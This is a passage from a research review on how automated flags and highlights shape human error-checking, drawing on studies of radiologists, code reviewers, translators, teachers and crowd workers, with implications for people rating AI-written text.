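Radiologists were using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, long before anyone flagged passages in AI-written text. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe simulated it with a letter-search task and tracked participants' eye movements. When a mark fell on the wrong letter, people were more likely to miss a target elsewhere. They also looked at less of the image when marks were present. They did not answer noticeably faster, so the marks seem to have narrowed the search rather than shortened it.

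Those images were artificial. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms both with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

With the AI's marks, the radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the region of the cancer, up from 4.4. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%. Total reading time hardly changed, so they moved attention from the rest of the image to the suspicious part. The AUC, a measure of how well their scores separated women with cancer from women without it, rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They detected 87.2% of the cancers with AI and 81.7% without, a difference that was not quite statistically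 significant.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. Critics of flags can cite the same figures as proof that marks make experts look at less. Both descriptions can hold as long as the AI is right about where to look, and here it usually was. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the 2012 experiment, noted in an editorial that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists working with it. They might have done better by trusting it more. The overall averages don't show what happened with cancers the AI missed, where a narrower search would do harm.

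Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a newer study in which Taib and colleagues found that radiologists' visual search changed only when the AI's suggestions were false. According to its summary, a "clean" AI result may be the riskiest situation for missed cancers because it can suppress the reader's normal search effort. The radiologists coped well with false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes what appears to be the same study, in which ten readers judged 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On one image, six of the ten readers marked a false finding alone, but only two did with AI. The equivalent on a rating screen would be raters who dismiss most false flags but don't read unflagged pages carefully enough.

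Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with chest X-rays. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, they showed three radiologists 180 X-rays, with and without boxes around suspected nodules. With the boxes, the radiologists' gaze reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding nodules quickly and then verifying thoroughly.

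This result has two limitations. The radiologists always saw the boxes in the first session and the plain images at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time and coverage could come from the task being unfamiliar at first. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for images in which the box was on a real nodule.

Their accuracy figures are more informative about the cases that worry critics. In 24 of the images, the nodule had no box, and in half of these a box marked something harmless instead. The published rates imply the following counts.

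| Radiologist's experience | Unmarked nodules found without boxes | Unmarked nodules found with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **11 years** | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| **5 years** | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| **1 year** | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

One radiologist was the best of the three at finding these nodules without boxes but missed nearly all of them with boxes. This radiologist was also by far the fastest reader and agreed with the AI's output most often. The other two did slightly better with boxes, perhaps because the boxes made them more alert. All three knew that the supposed AI missed one nodule in five. With only three readers, we can't say which reaction is more common, but averaging their results would hide how badly one did. The problem might not have been clear from gaze data either, since this radiologist also covered more of the lungs when a box was correct.

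### Does skill protect?

The experiment with the business letter is the best evidence that skill doesn't protect people, and one of the mammogram studies also supports this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

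In other studies, experts resisted bad advice better than less experienced people did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the marks. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

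Most of these results are about following wrong suggestions, and skill may work differently with unflagged errors. A false mark at least shows the expert where to look, and she can then judge it using what she knows about harmless features. Nothing prompts her to check something the AI overlooked. This would explain why very experienced readers could ignore falsely marked aneurysms while strong writers missed "role-out".

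The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, though. Word's false flags also misled the strong writers. And in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading AI output on malignant cases nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents but didn't reduce that of advanced residents. A misleading estimate for a malignant case presumably made the risk look low, which is similar to leaving an error unflagged. The advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so experience with the specific kind of case may protect people better than general ability.

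It is therefore doubtful that skill gives no protection, but there is better evidence that experts can lose much of their advantage, so a developer can't assume that hiring them solves the problem. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), a report on 42 people searching for polyps in videos of the colon, the radiologist Steve Halligan suggests that experienced readers may be less distracted by marks because they know the software misses things. If so, the protection comes partly from knowing the tool, and a newly hired rater lacks that knowledge even if she knows the subject well.

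### From images to text

Most of this evidence comes from images, which people search differently from text. A radiologist can look at the parts of a mammogram in any order and skip a region without losing the sense of the rest. A rater usually has to read a sentence to judge it, and often the sentences before it to understand it. Flags therefore can't draw her attention away from unflagged text as completely as a red circle draws it away from a row of letters. If a flag marks a conclusion as not following from its premises, she has to read those premises to check, even if they are unflagged.

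However, reading a sentence to understand it is a weaker check than reading it for errors. Someone reading "Go ahead with the complete role-out" for its meaning can miss the mistake, because the sentence makes sense and "role" sounds like "roll". In a long AI-written report, a wrong year or a misattributed quotation can go unnoticed in the same way. The order of reading therefore ensures that raters see an error but does little to make them notice it.

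The colon videos are closer to text in that they also present their material in a fixed order. The software's marks raised the share of polyps that people identified from 74% to 87%. But each video contained only one polyp, so the experiment couldn't test whether a marked polyp leads people to miss an unmarked one on screen at the same time, a possibility the researchers raised themselves. Halligan points out that a polyp is gone once it has moved out of view. A rater can scroll back, so a flag that briefly distracts her need not make her miss the next sentence.

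The reasons for stopping differ as well. In the search for the letter T, an image held at most one target, and after a false cue there was only a 1 in 5 chance of finding it elsewhere. A long text can contain many errors. If a report has five, and each has a 60% chance of being flagged regardless of the others, all five are flagged in only about 8% of such reports. In the other 92%, a rater who stops after checking the flagged passages misses at least one error. Stopping early is therefore much harder to justify here than in the laboratory. Raters who stop for strategic reasons should do so less often, while those who stop from habit would miss more errors.

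Stopping also saves raters more time than it saved people in the laboratory, who gained about a second per image. A rater who skims the unflagged part of a long answer can save many minutes. Earlier research on visual search also found that people who find one target are more likely to miss a second, even when nothing on the screen is marked. Confirming a flag might therefore discourage further searching simply because the rater has found something.

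Unlike a search for a single letter or nodule, checking text can require comparing two passages. A report may state on its first page that a trial had 240 participants and on its sixth that 130 received the drug and 130 the placebo. Each sentence looks fine alone, and a rater will notice the error only if she reads both carefully and remembers the first when she reaches the second. If she has a 60% chance of reading each unflagged sentence carefully, independently of the others, she has only a 36% chance of reading both carefully, so she would miss most such contradictions.

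Flaggers may also be weak at catching contradictions, since a model that scores claims one at a time can't directly detect that two of them conflict. A flag on either sentence could still help a great deal by prompting the rater to compare it with the rest. Without a flag, she would have to compare sentences herself, and nobody checks all 780 possible pairs in a 40-sentence report. Careful readers find contradictions by keeping the whole text in mind as they read, which is harder for someone who moves from one flag to the next.

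## Do readers check flagged text more deeply?

Supporters and critics of flags both assume that a flag draws a rater's attention to the marked passage, but a rater can pay more attention to a passage without checking it any better. Suppose a flag marks the sentence "The trial lasted 18 months". One rater opens the source, finds that the trial lasted 12 months, and reports the error. Another reads the sentence twice, sees nothing odd, and reports an error anyway because of the flag. Both spent extra time on the sentence, but only the rater who opened the source would have noticed if the flag had been wrong.

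### Marked text and memory

Most research on marked text comes from education, where marks show students what to learn. One reason to expect marks to work is the isolation effect, the finding that people remember an item better when it differs from those around it. For example, people will probably remember the word "tiger" better after studying it in a list of kitchen tools than in a list of animals. A highlighted sentence stands out from plain text in much the same way.

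In 1974, Fowler and Barker tested how highlighting affects students' learning from long texts. Econlib (2015) quotes a summary of the experiment from a review of common study techniques by Dunlosky and colleagues. Undergraduates had an hour to study about 8,000 words of magazine articles on boredom and city life. Some only read the articles, others highlighted what they thought important, and the rest received copies the second group had highlighted. A week later, everyone briefly reviewed the material and took a multiple-choice test. Neither kind of highlighting raised overall scores. Students who did their own highlighting did better on questions about the passages they had marked. Students given the highlighted copies benefited less from the same marks. The benefit came with a small loss on questions about unmarked passages.

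In a thesis on text marking, Marzouk concludes that marking helps mainly because learners have to judge whether each passage deserves a mark. Raters who see a model's flags are like students given a text that someone else has marked. If that is right, the flags take away the part of the work that helps raters most, which is judging what to mark.

Later research reports better results for marks that readers did not make themselves. Much of it concerns signalling, the use of cues to show readers which parts of a text or picture matter or how the material is organised. QIC-WD's *Signaling in Training*, a guide for people who train child welfare workers, lists underlining, bold type, headings, arrows and summaries as examples. Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German review for teachers, summarises a meta-analysis in which Schneider and colleagues pooled 103 studies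 with 12,201 participants. They expressed each effect as g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What the studies measured | Effect of signals (g) |
|---|---|
| **Remembering the material** | 0.53 |
| **Applying it to new problems** | 0.33 |
| **Time spent looking at the marked parts** | 0.39 |
| **Total learning time** | 0.30 |
| **Reduction in mental load** | 0.25 |

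An effect of 0.53 means that about 70% of learners with signals remembered more than the average learner without them. The gaze result confirms that marks attract attention, but most signals in texts were headings or bold words that showed how the material was organised. Of the comparisons that measured memory, 57 used such signals and only two used coloured print or underlining, which look more like flags.

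A 2022 meta-analysis of highlighting alone covered 36 articles from 1938 to 2019. Instructors' highlighting improved both memory and comprehension, with an average effect of 0.44 on each. Students' own highlighting improved memory by 0.36 but had no reliable effect on comprehension. These results seem to conflict with those of Fowler and Barker, whose students gained less from other people's marks. The most likely explanation is that instructors choose better passages than fellow students do.

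Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez reported in 2009 that college students understood passages less well when someone had highlighted the wrong parts, and were also worse at judging how well they had understood. A rater who sees many false flags could likewise understand the text less well without realising it, and so have little reason to reread it.

Researchers disagree about whether signals help knowledgeable readers as much as beginners. *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning* (Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, 2016) pooled studies of cues that link a text to its pictures and found the clearest benefits for learners who knew little about the subject. Schneider and colleagues found no such pattern, and their estimates were slightly higher for learners who knew more. It is hard to predict from this research whether flags would help expert raters more or less than novices.

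The bigger problem is that nearly all these studies tested how well people learned from correct text. A highlight in a textbook means that the sentence is worth learning, whereas a flag means that it may be wrong. A student who memorises a highlighted "18 months" has used the highlight as intended, even if the trial lasted 12 months. According to QIC-WD, signals seem to work by reducing the mental effort of learning. Checking a claim usually takes more effort than reading it, so flags may not have the same benefit.

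### Marked errors that readers still believe

A few experiments have marked errors in a text and measured what readers did with them. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, gave people stories that contained both true and false information about the world. Some of the phrases that needed judging appeared in red, so readers only had to decide whether they were correct, without having to find them first. When readers later answered general knowledge questions, they were more likely to repeat an error from a story if it had appeared in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact.

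Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers absorb errors because they don't check claims, not because they have trouble finding them. The isolation effect would also predict this result, since a phrase in red is easier to remember whether or not it is true. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* describes a similar effect in research on eyewitness memory. People who read a misleading account of an event were more likely to repeat its false details when the researchers had emphasised the critical details in the text.

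More reading time doesn't seem to make readers less likely to repeat errors from stories. Other researchers slowed the stories down or had people read them several times, and neither helped. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that stories might contain errors did not help either. Students relied less on the errors only when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, and even then they repeated some.

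An older experiment also suggests that making a judgment matters more than seeing a mark. Students read an article on a computer screen, either in plain print or with colours showing how important each idea was. After each paragraph, they responded to statements that tested either rote memory or meaning. The colours did not affect how much they later recalled, but the students who had to think about meaning recalled more.

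There are good reasons not to apply the story experiments directly to raters. People read fiction mainly to follow the plot, while a rater's job is to find mistakes, so she is more like the students who had to press a key. The experiments also measured what people remembered later, whereas a rater reports an error while it is in front of her. A reader could notice a false date and still give it in a later test because it came to mind first. Still, the experiments show that people can look straight at a marked false claim and fail to reject it.

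People took longer and made more errors with unhelpful highlighting than with none in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, where they judged whether statements about a plan were true or false. They made the most errors when a statement was true but the highlights were on an irrelevant part of the plan. They seem to have learned to expect highlights on the relevant part, and so looked at the highlighted parts first for confirmation. Long reading times on a rating screen may therefore reflect confusion rather than careful checking.

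### Highlights on AI-written code

The experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, introduced earlier, is much closer to rating. Thirty programmers had ten minutes per problem to fix faulty AI-written solutions to three short problems. Each programmer saw one solution without highlights, one with highlights on tokens the AI had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

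| | Plain code | Improbable tokens highlighted | Often-edited tokens highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time per problem** | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| **Programmers who ran out of time** | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| **Share of tests passed** | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on often-edited tokens than with highlights on improbable ones. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit. The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that good highlights speed people up than that they help them produce correct code.

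Programmers changed or removed 65% of the often-edited tokens when these were highlighted, but only about 47% of the same tokens in plain code. Highlighting improbable tokens, many of which were correct, raised the share that programmers changed only from 23% to 26%. This suggests that they were not simply editing whatever was highlighted. But they may not have checked the improbable tokens much either, since one programmer reported ignoring these highlights completely because there were so many.

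With good highlights, programmers left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens in plain code. The plain-code figure includes the tokens most in need of changing. Without those tokens, a rough calculation from the published averages puts it at about 87% too, so the gap is not good evidence that programmers neglected the unhighlighted code.

A programmer can act quickly on a correct highlight and pass every available test, yet submit faulty code for lack of a thorough check. In one problem, the AI's code for converting a number to base 7 added an extra zero to every answer. The only highlight based on earlier edits was on that zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests that the programmers could run, but the code still handled one special case wrongly. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight submitted code with that mistake, taking 6.8 minutes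 on average. So did two of the eleven with plain code, who averaged 7.5 minutes. These numbers are far too small to show that the highlight caused the mistake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Highlights without reasons may also leave people unsure what to check, whereas a critique model's comment gives the rater a claim to test. Programmers rated the better highlights 3.9 out of 7 for usefulness, about neutral. One complained that a highlight did not show whether to delete the token or add something, or whether the whole line was wrong. The less experienced programmers had more trouble working out what to do with the highlights.

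Vasconcelos and colleagues had hoped that highlights would reduce automation bias by directing people to doubtful code. They write that faster work and better-targeted edits do not yet show such a reduction, and warn that programmers may go from trusting the code too much to trusting the highlights too much. They also point out that a model trained on people's edits will not highlight the kinds of mistakes that people never notice, because people never edit them. Such highlights can still save programmers time on mistakes that people already find.

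Other marks have made people more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research by Lank and colleagues in which highlighting recognition errors in handwriting-to-text software slowed users down and reduced the number of errors they missed. Users of such software can usually find a mistake on a second look by comparing the result with what they wrote, but rereading a report may not reveal a wrong date.

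### False flags on a student paper

If flags prompted people to check a passage, false flags should do little harm beyond wasting time. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) had 214 university teachers grade the same student paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a made-up AI-detection report showing that either 7% or 87% of the paper was AI-written. About half the teachers also saw four of the paper's sentences in red. These sentences were conventionally worded but had no obvious errors of fact or logic.

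| Average score out of 100 | No red sentences | Four red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Report gave 7% AI content** | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| **Report gave 87% AI content** | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The red sentences made no reliable difference to the score with the 7% report, although teachers rated the paper's language somewhat lower. With the 87% report, they lowered the score by nine points. The teachers who saw them also rated the paper's logical structure lower, at 2.9 out of 7 instead of 3.5, even though the red marking had nothing to do with its logic. These teachers were more inclined to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how the paper was written.

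The red sentences seem to have given teachers apparent evidence for a suspicion the 87% figure had already raised. A rater who reads on a report's first page that a model found many problems may likewise treat the flags below as evidence of those problems. However, Du and colleagues used only one paper. The red sentences also came with a prompt to review them, so the colour may not have caused the whole effect. In addition, the marks concerned who wrote the text, which the teachers had no way to check. Raters who can compare a claim with a source might resist false flags better.

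### When a correction takes extra work

How people respond to a suspected error also depends on how much work each response takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and one value that supposedly came from an AI, though the researchers had chosen the values themselves. Half the workers only had to say whether the value was correct, while the others also had to enter the right value whenever they called one wrong. The researchers scored seven screens per worker, four of which had a wrong value.

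The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the finding that workers who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. These workers accepted more of the wrong values but rejected fewer of the correct ones, so overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. Accuracy did not differ in an analysis that accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

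Beck and colleagues interpret the fall in corrections as reduced engagement, and workers who wanted to avoid extra typing would object less often to both wrong and correct values. But having to find the right value could also have improved some checks, because a worker who suspected an error might discover in the table that the AI's value was correct. The published averages can't separate these explanations, but they show that the number of corrections is a poor measure of how well people check.

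Time on screen was no better as a measure of checking. Workers spent 54 seconds on screens with a wrong value and 55 on screens with a correct one, and they took the same time whether their answer was right or wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not raise accuracy. Workers who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI changed more values, including more that were already correct, but were more accurate overall.

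Pointing to a passage doesn't help much when the reader lacks the knowledge to judge it. The workers knew exactly which value to check, as they would with a flag. They caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

Beck and colleagues tested suggested values, which took more work to object to than to accept. In a rating interface, either confirming or dismissing a flag can take more work. If a rater has to describe each error she confirms but can dismiss a flag with one click, she will probably confirm fewer flags, both true and false. If she has to justify each dismissal, she will probably confirm more of both. Neither change would mean that she had become better or worse at judging the text.

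### Telling checking from compliance

To find out whether flags improve checking, researchers need to know how raters respond to both true and false flags. They also need a group that reads the same sentences without flags, since raters would have reported some errors anyway. Suppose 100 sentences are flagged and 50 of them contain a real error. The invented results below show two ways flags could double the number of errors raters report.

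| | Real errors reported, out of 50 | Correct sentences reported as wrong, out of 50 | Ability to tell them apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same sentences without flags** | 20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| **With flags, raters often trust them** | 40 | 20 | 1.1 |
| **With flags, raters check them** | 40 | 5 | 2.1 |

The last column uses a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can distinguish two things from how readily they say yes. The formula is

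d′ = z(share of real errors reported) − z(share of correct sentences reported as wrong),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Without flags, the shares are 40% and 10%, which gives −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0. Trusting raters report 80% and 40%, which gives 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. They have become much more willing to call a flagged sentence wrong but hardly any better at recognising which ones are wrong. Raters who check report 80% and 10%, and their d′ roughly doubles.

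Counting only confirmed errors would show no difference between trusting and careful raters, because both groups confirm 40. Counting all the flags that raters act on would be more misleading, because the trusting raters act on 60 and the careful ones on 45. Counting edits inside highlights, a common measure in studies of translators, has the same weakness unless researchers also know which edits were needed.

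Few experiments report enough to fill in such a table, and the partial evidence is mixed. The students who accepted Word's false underlines and the teachers who marked down a paper for four harmless sentences resemble the trusting raters. The programmers behaved more like careful raters, changing highlighted tokens much more often when the highlights were good than when they were poor. The specialists in *DeepFact* did too, mostly keeping their correct answers when the AI agent wrongly disagreed.

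The programmers could run the code and the specialists could examine the agent's reasons, but the teachers had no way to find out who had written the red sentences. This difference may explain why some people test a flag and others defer to it. The students editing the business letter don't fit this explanation well, because they could have checked Word's advice against their own knowledge of grammar. An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving only some raters a source to check, while showing all of them the same true and false flags.

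## Do raters miss more errors in unflagged text?

Critics of flags predict that raters will miss more of the unflagged errors than they would if nothing were flagged. McAleese and colleagues did not measure this. Four other experiments with AI-generated flags, one on code and three on translation, allow at least a rough comparison between people with and without flags, but their results disagree.

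### Code reviews that start from ChatGPT's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience to review programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had seeded 48 errors across twelve programs, including mistakes in logic, duplicated code and comments that didn't match the code. They avoided very obvious errors, such as ones that crash the program. One error made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

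The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- In the manual condition, they had no help.
- In the assisted condition, the review already contained comments from ChatGPT, running GPT-4. Developers could keep, edit or delete these and add their own.
- In the complete-review condition, the comments pointed out every seeded error. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that they were automatic.

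| | Manual | Assisted | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issues in the supplied comments (average)** | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| **Supplied issues that developers kept (average)** | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| **Issues in the finished review (average)** | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| **Seeded errors in the finished review (median)** | 50% | 50% | about 100% |
| **Different lines commented on, all reviews together** | 484 | 371 | 407 |
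| **Time per review (average)** | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, although the averages in their table imply about 81%. The ChatGPT-assisted reviews listed more issues than the manual ones, but no more of the seeded errors.

ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the seeded errors on average. If the assisted developers kept every correct comment, they found only about one in seven of the errors ChatGPT missed (8 of every 58). Tufano and colleagues conclude that the comments biased the developers, who mostly looked at the code ChatGPT had flagged.

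Whether ChatGPT's comments made developers miss more of the 58 errors it didn't name depends on which errors the manual reviewers found. Suppose ChatGPT names 42 of 100 seeded errors, developers who see its comments find 8 of the other 58, and manual reviewers find 50 in total. If those 50 include all 42 that ChatGPT named, the manual reviewers also found 8 of the other 58, and the comments did no harm. If the 50 include only 30 of the 42, the manual reviewers found 20 of the other 58, and the assisted developers missed 12 errors that they would have found alone.

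Some loss seems likely, because people who overlook half the errors would probably overlook some of those that ChatGPT named. But ChatGPT may have named mainly the easy ones, which would make the loss small. Tufano and colleagues don't report how often manual reviewers found the errors that ChatGPT missed, but they have published their data, so other researchers may be able to work it out.

The complete-review condition offers some evidence that supplied comments don't narrow developers' search. The programs had four seeded errors on average, and manual reviewers found about half of them, so roughly 5.7 of the 7.7 issues in a manual review were other problems. In the complete-review condition, developers kept all four supplied issues and reported 5.6 others. By this rough count, they found about as many unflagged problems as developers who had no comments.

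These other problems were milder than the seeded errors. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The seeded errors averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the other problems that manual reviewers found and 1.6 for those that ChatGPT named. In one mild case, ChatGPT called a method's logic sound but suggested adding comments to explain it. The number of other problems reported is only slightly reassuring, because developers who keep reporting small problems may still overlook serious ones.

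Across all reviews, assisted developers also commented on 371 different lines, 23% fewer than manual reviewers, even though individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in both conditions. On one program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three assisted reviewers raised three. This overlap makes each extra reviewer less useful, although much of it is automatic because developers who keep the same comments mark the same lines.

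Unlike people in the laboratory search for the letter T, who finished early, the assisted developers took longer on average than the manual reviewers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers in the complete-review condition spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer review agents, still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust AI-written reviews too much. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's comments made almost no difference to a developer's chance of reporting a seeded error, but with 24 reviews per condition, the experiment can't rule out sizeable effects in either direction. If manual reviewers find half of the errors, assisted reviewers could plausibly find anywhere from a third to two thirds.

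Comments from human colleagues don't seem to make reviewers miss other errors. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers review code and showed some of them an existing comment from a colleague about a bug. The comment could remind reviewers to look for a kind of bug they would otherwise have overlooked, and it did not change their chances of finding other kinds. However, nine comments from ChatGPT could look like a full review, which a single comment from a colleague would not.

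### Nonsense in short translations

Zouhar and colleagues tested unflagged errors more directly. They hired 21 professional translators to judge English-to-German translations in segments averaging 18 words. In 12 of every 100 segments, the researchers replaced part of the translation with nonsense and left it unflagged. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The flagging model had correctly marked "He", which should have been "They", but "squirrels are never" had no flag. Translators also saw the undamaged version of each of these segments at another point, so the researchers could compare the two scores.

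| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Translator marked the nonsense** | 56% | 71% |
| **Translator scored the damaged version lower** | 86% | 76% |
| **Average score, undamaged version** | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| **Average score, damaged version** | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Judged by the marks, translators with flags were better at catching unflagged errors. Judged by the scores, they were worse.

The marks are a poor measure of what translators noticed. Translators without flags marked the nonsense in 56% of checks but gave the damaged version a lower score in 86%, so in at least 30% of checks they lowered the score without marking the nonsense. Translators with flags may have been more willing to mark it because their screens already showed many marks. Their finished segments averaged 1.6 marked errors, compared with fewer than 0.5 for translators without flags.

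The scores are also hard to interpret. A translator who overlooked the nonsense could still have scored the damaged version lower by chance. Translators with flags gave the undamaged versions lower scores than translators without flags did, perhaps because of the flags on them, which left less room for a drop. Both groups gave the damaged versions the same average score. The checks therefore show no large loss of attention to unflagged text, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

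Zouhar and colleagues also looked at the segments in which the flagging model found no errors, about a quarter of the total. Translators left 88% of these unchanged, which the researchers take as evidence that the model misses little. Inattentive translators could produce the same figure. Out of 100 unflagged segments, translators would leave 88 unchanged if 12 contained an error and they found every one, or if 40 contained an error and they found only 12.

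Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the model misses so few errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, two detectors, one of them a later version of the same flagging method, covered only 33–44% of the errors that highly skilled translators marked in an especially thorough check. Many of the remaining errors were subtle, so ordinary raters might have missed them with or without flags.

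Translators were more likely to add a flag to a segment that already had some. They added at least one to 12% of segments with no flags, about 20% of those with one and 35% of those with four. There are two simpler explanations for this than flags making people search harder nearby. Bad translations tend to contain more errors, both flagged and unflagged. And to move a misplaced flag, translators had to delete it and draw a new one, which counted as an addition.

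### Lower scores and closer agreement

The flags also lowered the scores that a developer would use, from an average of 81.8 out of 100 to 76.7. The lower scores may be more accurate if translators without flags overlooked real errors, but a screen full of marks can also make an acceptable translation look bad.

Translators agreed more closely when they saw flags. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. When some of the translators repeated their work two months later, the correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.49 with flags and 0.22 without. Zouhar and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of quality. But translators would also agree more closely if seeing the same flags led them to overlook the same unflagged errors.

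A comparison with outside ratings counts against that explanation. Other professionals had already annotated the same translations. On individual segments, translators who saw flags gave scores that matched these annotations better than the scores of translators who didn't. Shared flags can't explain this, because the other professionals had worked without them. However the flags affected the translators' search for errors, their scores seem to have become more accurate overall.

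The ranking of translation systems is more concerning. GPT-4 produced the flags and was also one of the systems tested. It ranked first both in the flagging model's own ratings and in those of translators who saw its flags. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the same model that produces the flags, and suggest using two different models to produce them.

Unflagged errors could bias ratings in GPT-4's favour even if translators judged every flag perfectly. Suppose GPT-4 tends to mistranslate a certain idiom and also misses that mistake when it checks translations. Translators then see the mistake without a flag, but see another system's typical mistakes flagged. If they are worse at finding unflagged errors, they will overrate GPT-4. Developers run the same risk when they rate a model with help from a critique model of the same family.

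### Marks that miss most of the errors

In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, professional translators kept looking for errors when the automatic error marks were clearly incomplete. The translators, who regularly annotate errors, judged news articles translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. Working from scratch, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did. Starting from the automatic marks, they deleted about a quarter, kept or adjusted the rest, and added 174 new marks for every 100 automatic ones in Chinese–English and 202 in English–German.

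These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the translators overlooked unmarked errors that they would otherwise have found.

| For every 100 automatic marks | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors marked by translators working from scratch** | 270 | 270 |
| **Automatic marks that assisted translators kept or adjusted** | 71 | 75 |
| **New errors that assisted translators added** | 174 | 202 |
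| **Total errors marked by assisted translators** | 245 | 277 |

Translators working from scratch found 270 errors in Chinese–English, and the automatic systems had correctly marked at most 71 of them. These translators therefore found at least 199 errors that the systems had not correctly marked, while assisted translators added only 174. In English–German, the same calculation gives at least 195 errors for translators working from scratch, compared with 202 added by assisted translators.

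So translators may have overlooked some additional unmarked errors in Chinese–English, while the English–German figures are consistent with no loss. The estimate assumes that each mark corresponds to one error, and it mixes an overall ratio with percentages averaged across translators, so a gap as small as 25 errors may not be real. Still, the figures make it unlikely that these translators dealt only with the marks.

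Riley and colleagues also judged the quality of annotations by comparing them with a standard set, which one translator had made and the same or another translator had then revised, without automatic marks at either step. Annotations that started from automatic marks matched this standard at least as well as annotations made from scratch, and usually slightly better. They also took 12% less time in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German.

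Translators miss many errors even without machine flags. When the translators in this experiment reviewed their own annotations, they found 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German. Therefore, when a rater misses an unflagged error, the flags are not necessarily the cause.

Some raters were much less careful than average. Riley and colleagues put false error marks on randomly chosen words in one document per language pair. The median translator left 9% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German, but one translator left 79% unchanged.

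### Edits outside the highlights

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, compared what translators did to the same unflagged text with and without flags elsewhere. Twenty-four professional translators corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts, half of them working in Italian and half in Dutch. For each language, three translators worked in each of four conditions:

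- One group saw no highlights.
- One saw highlights on words about which the translation model was uncertain.
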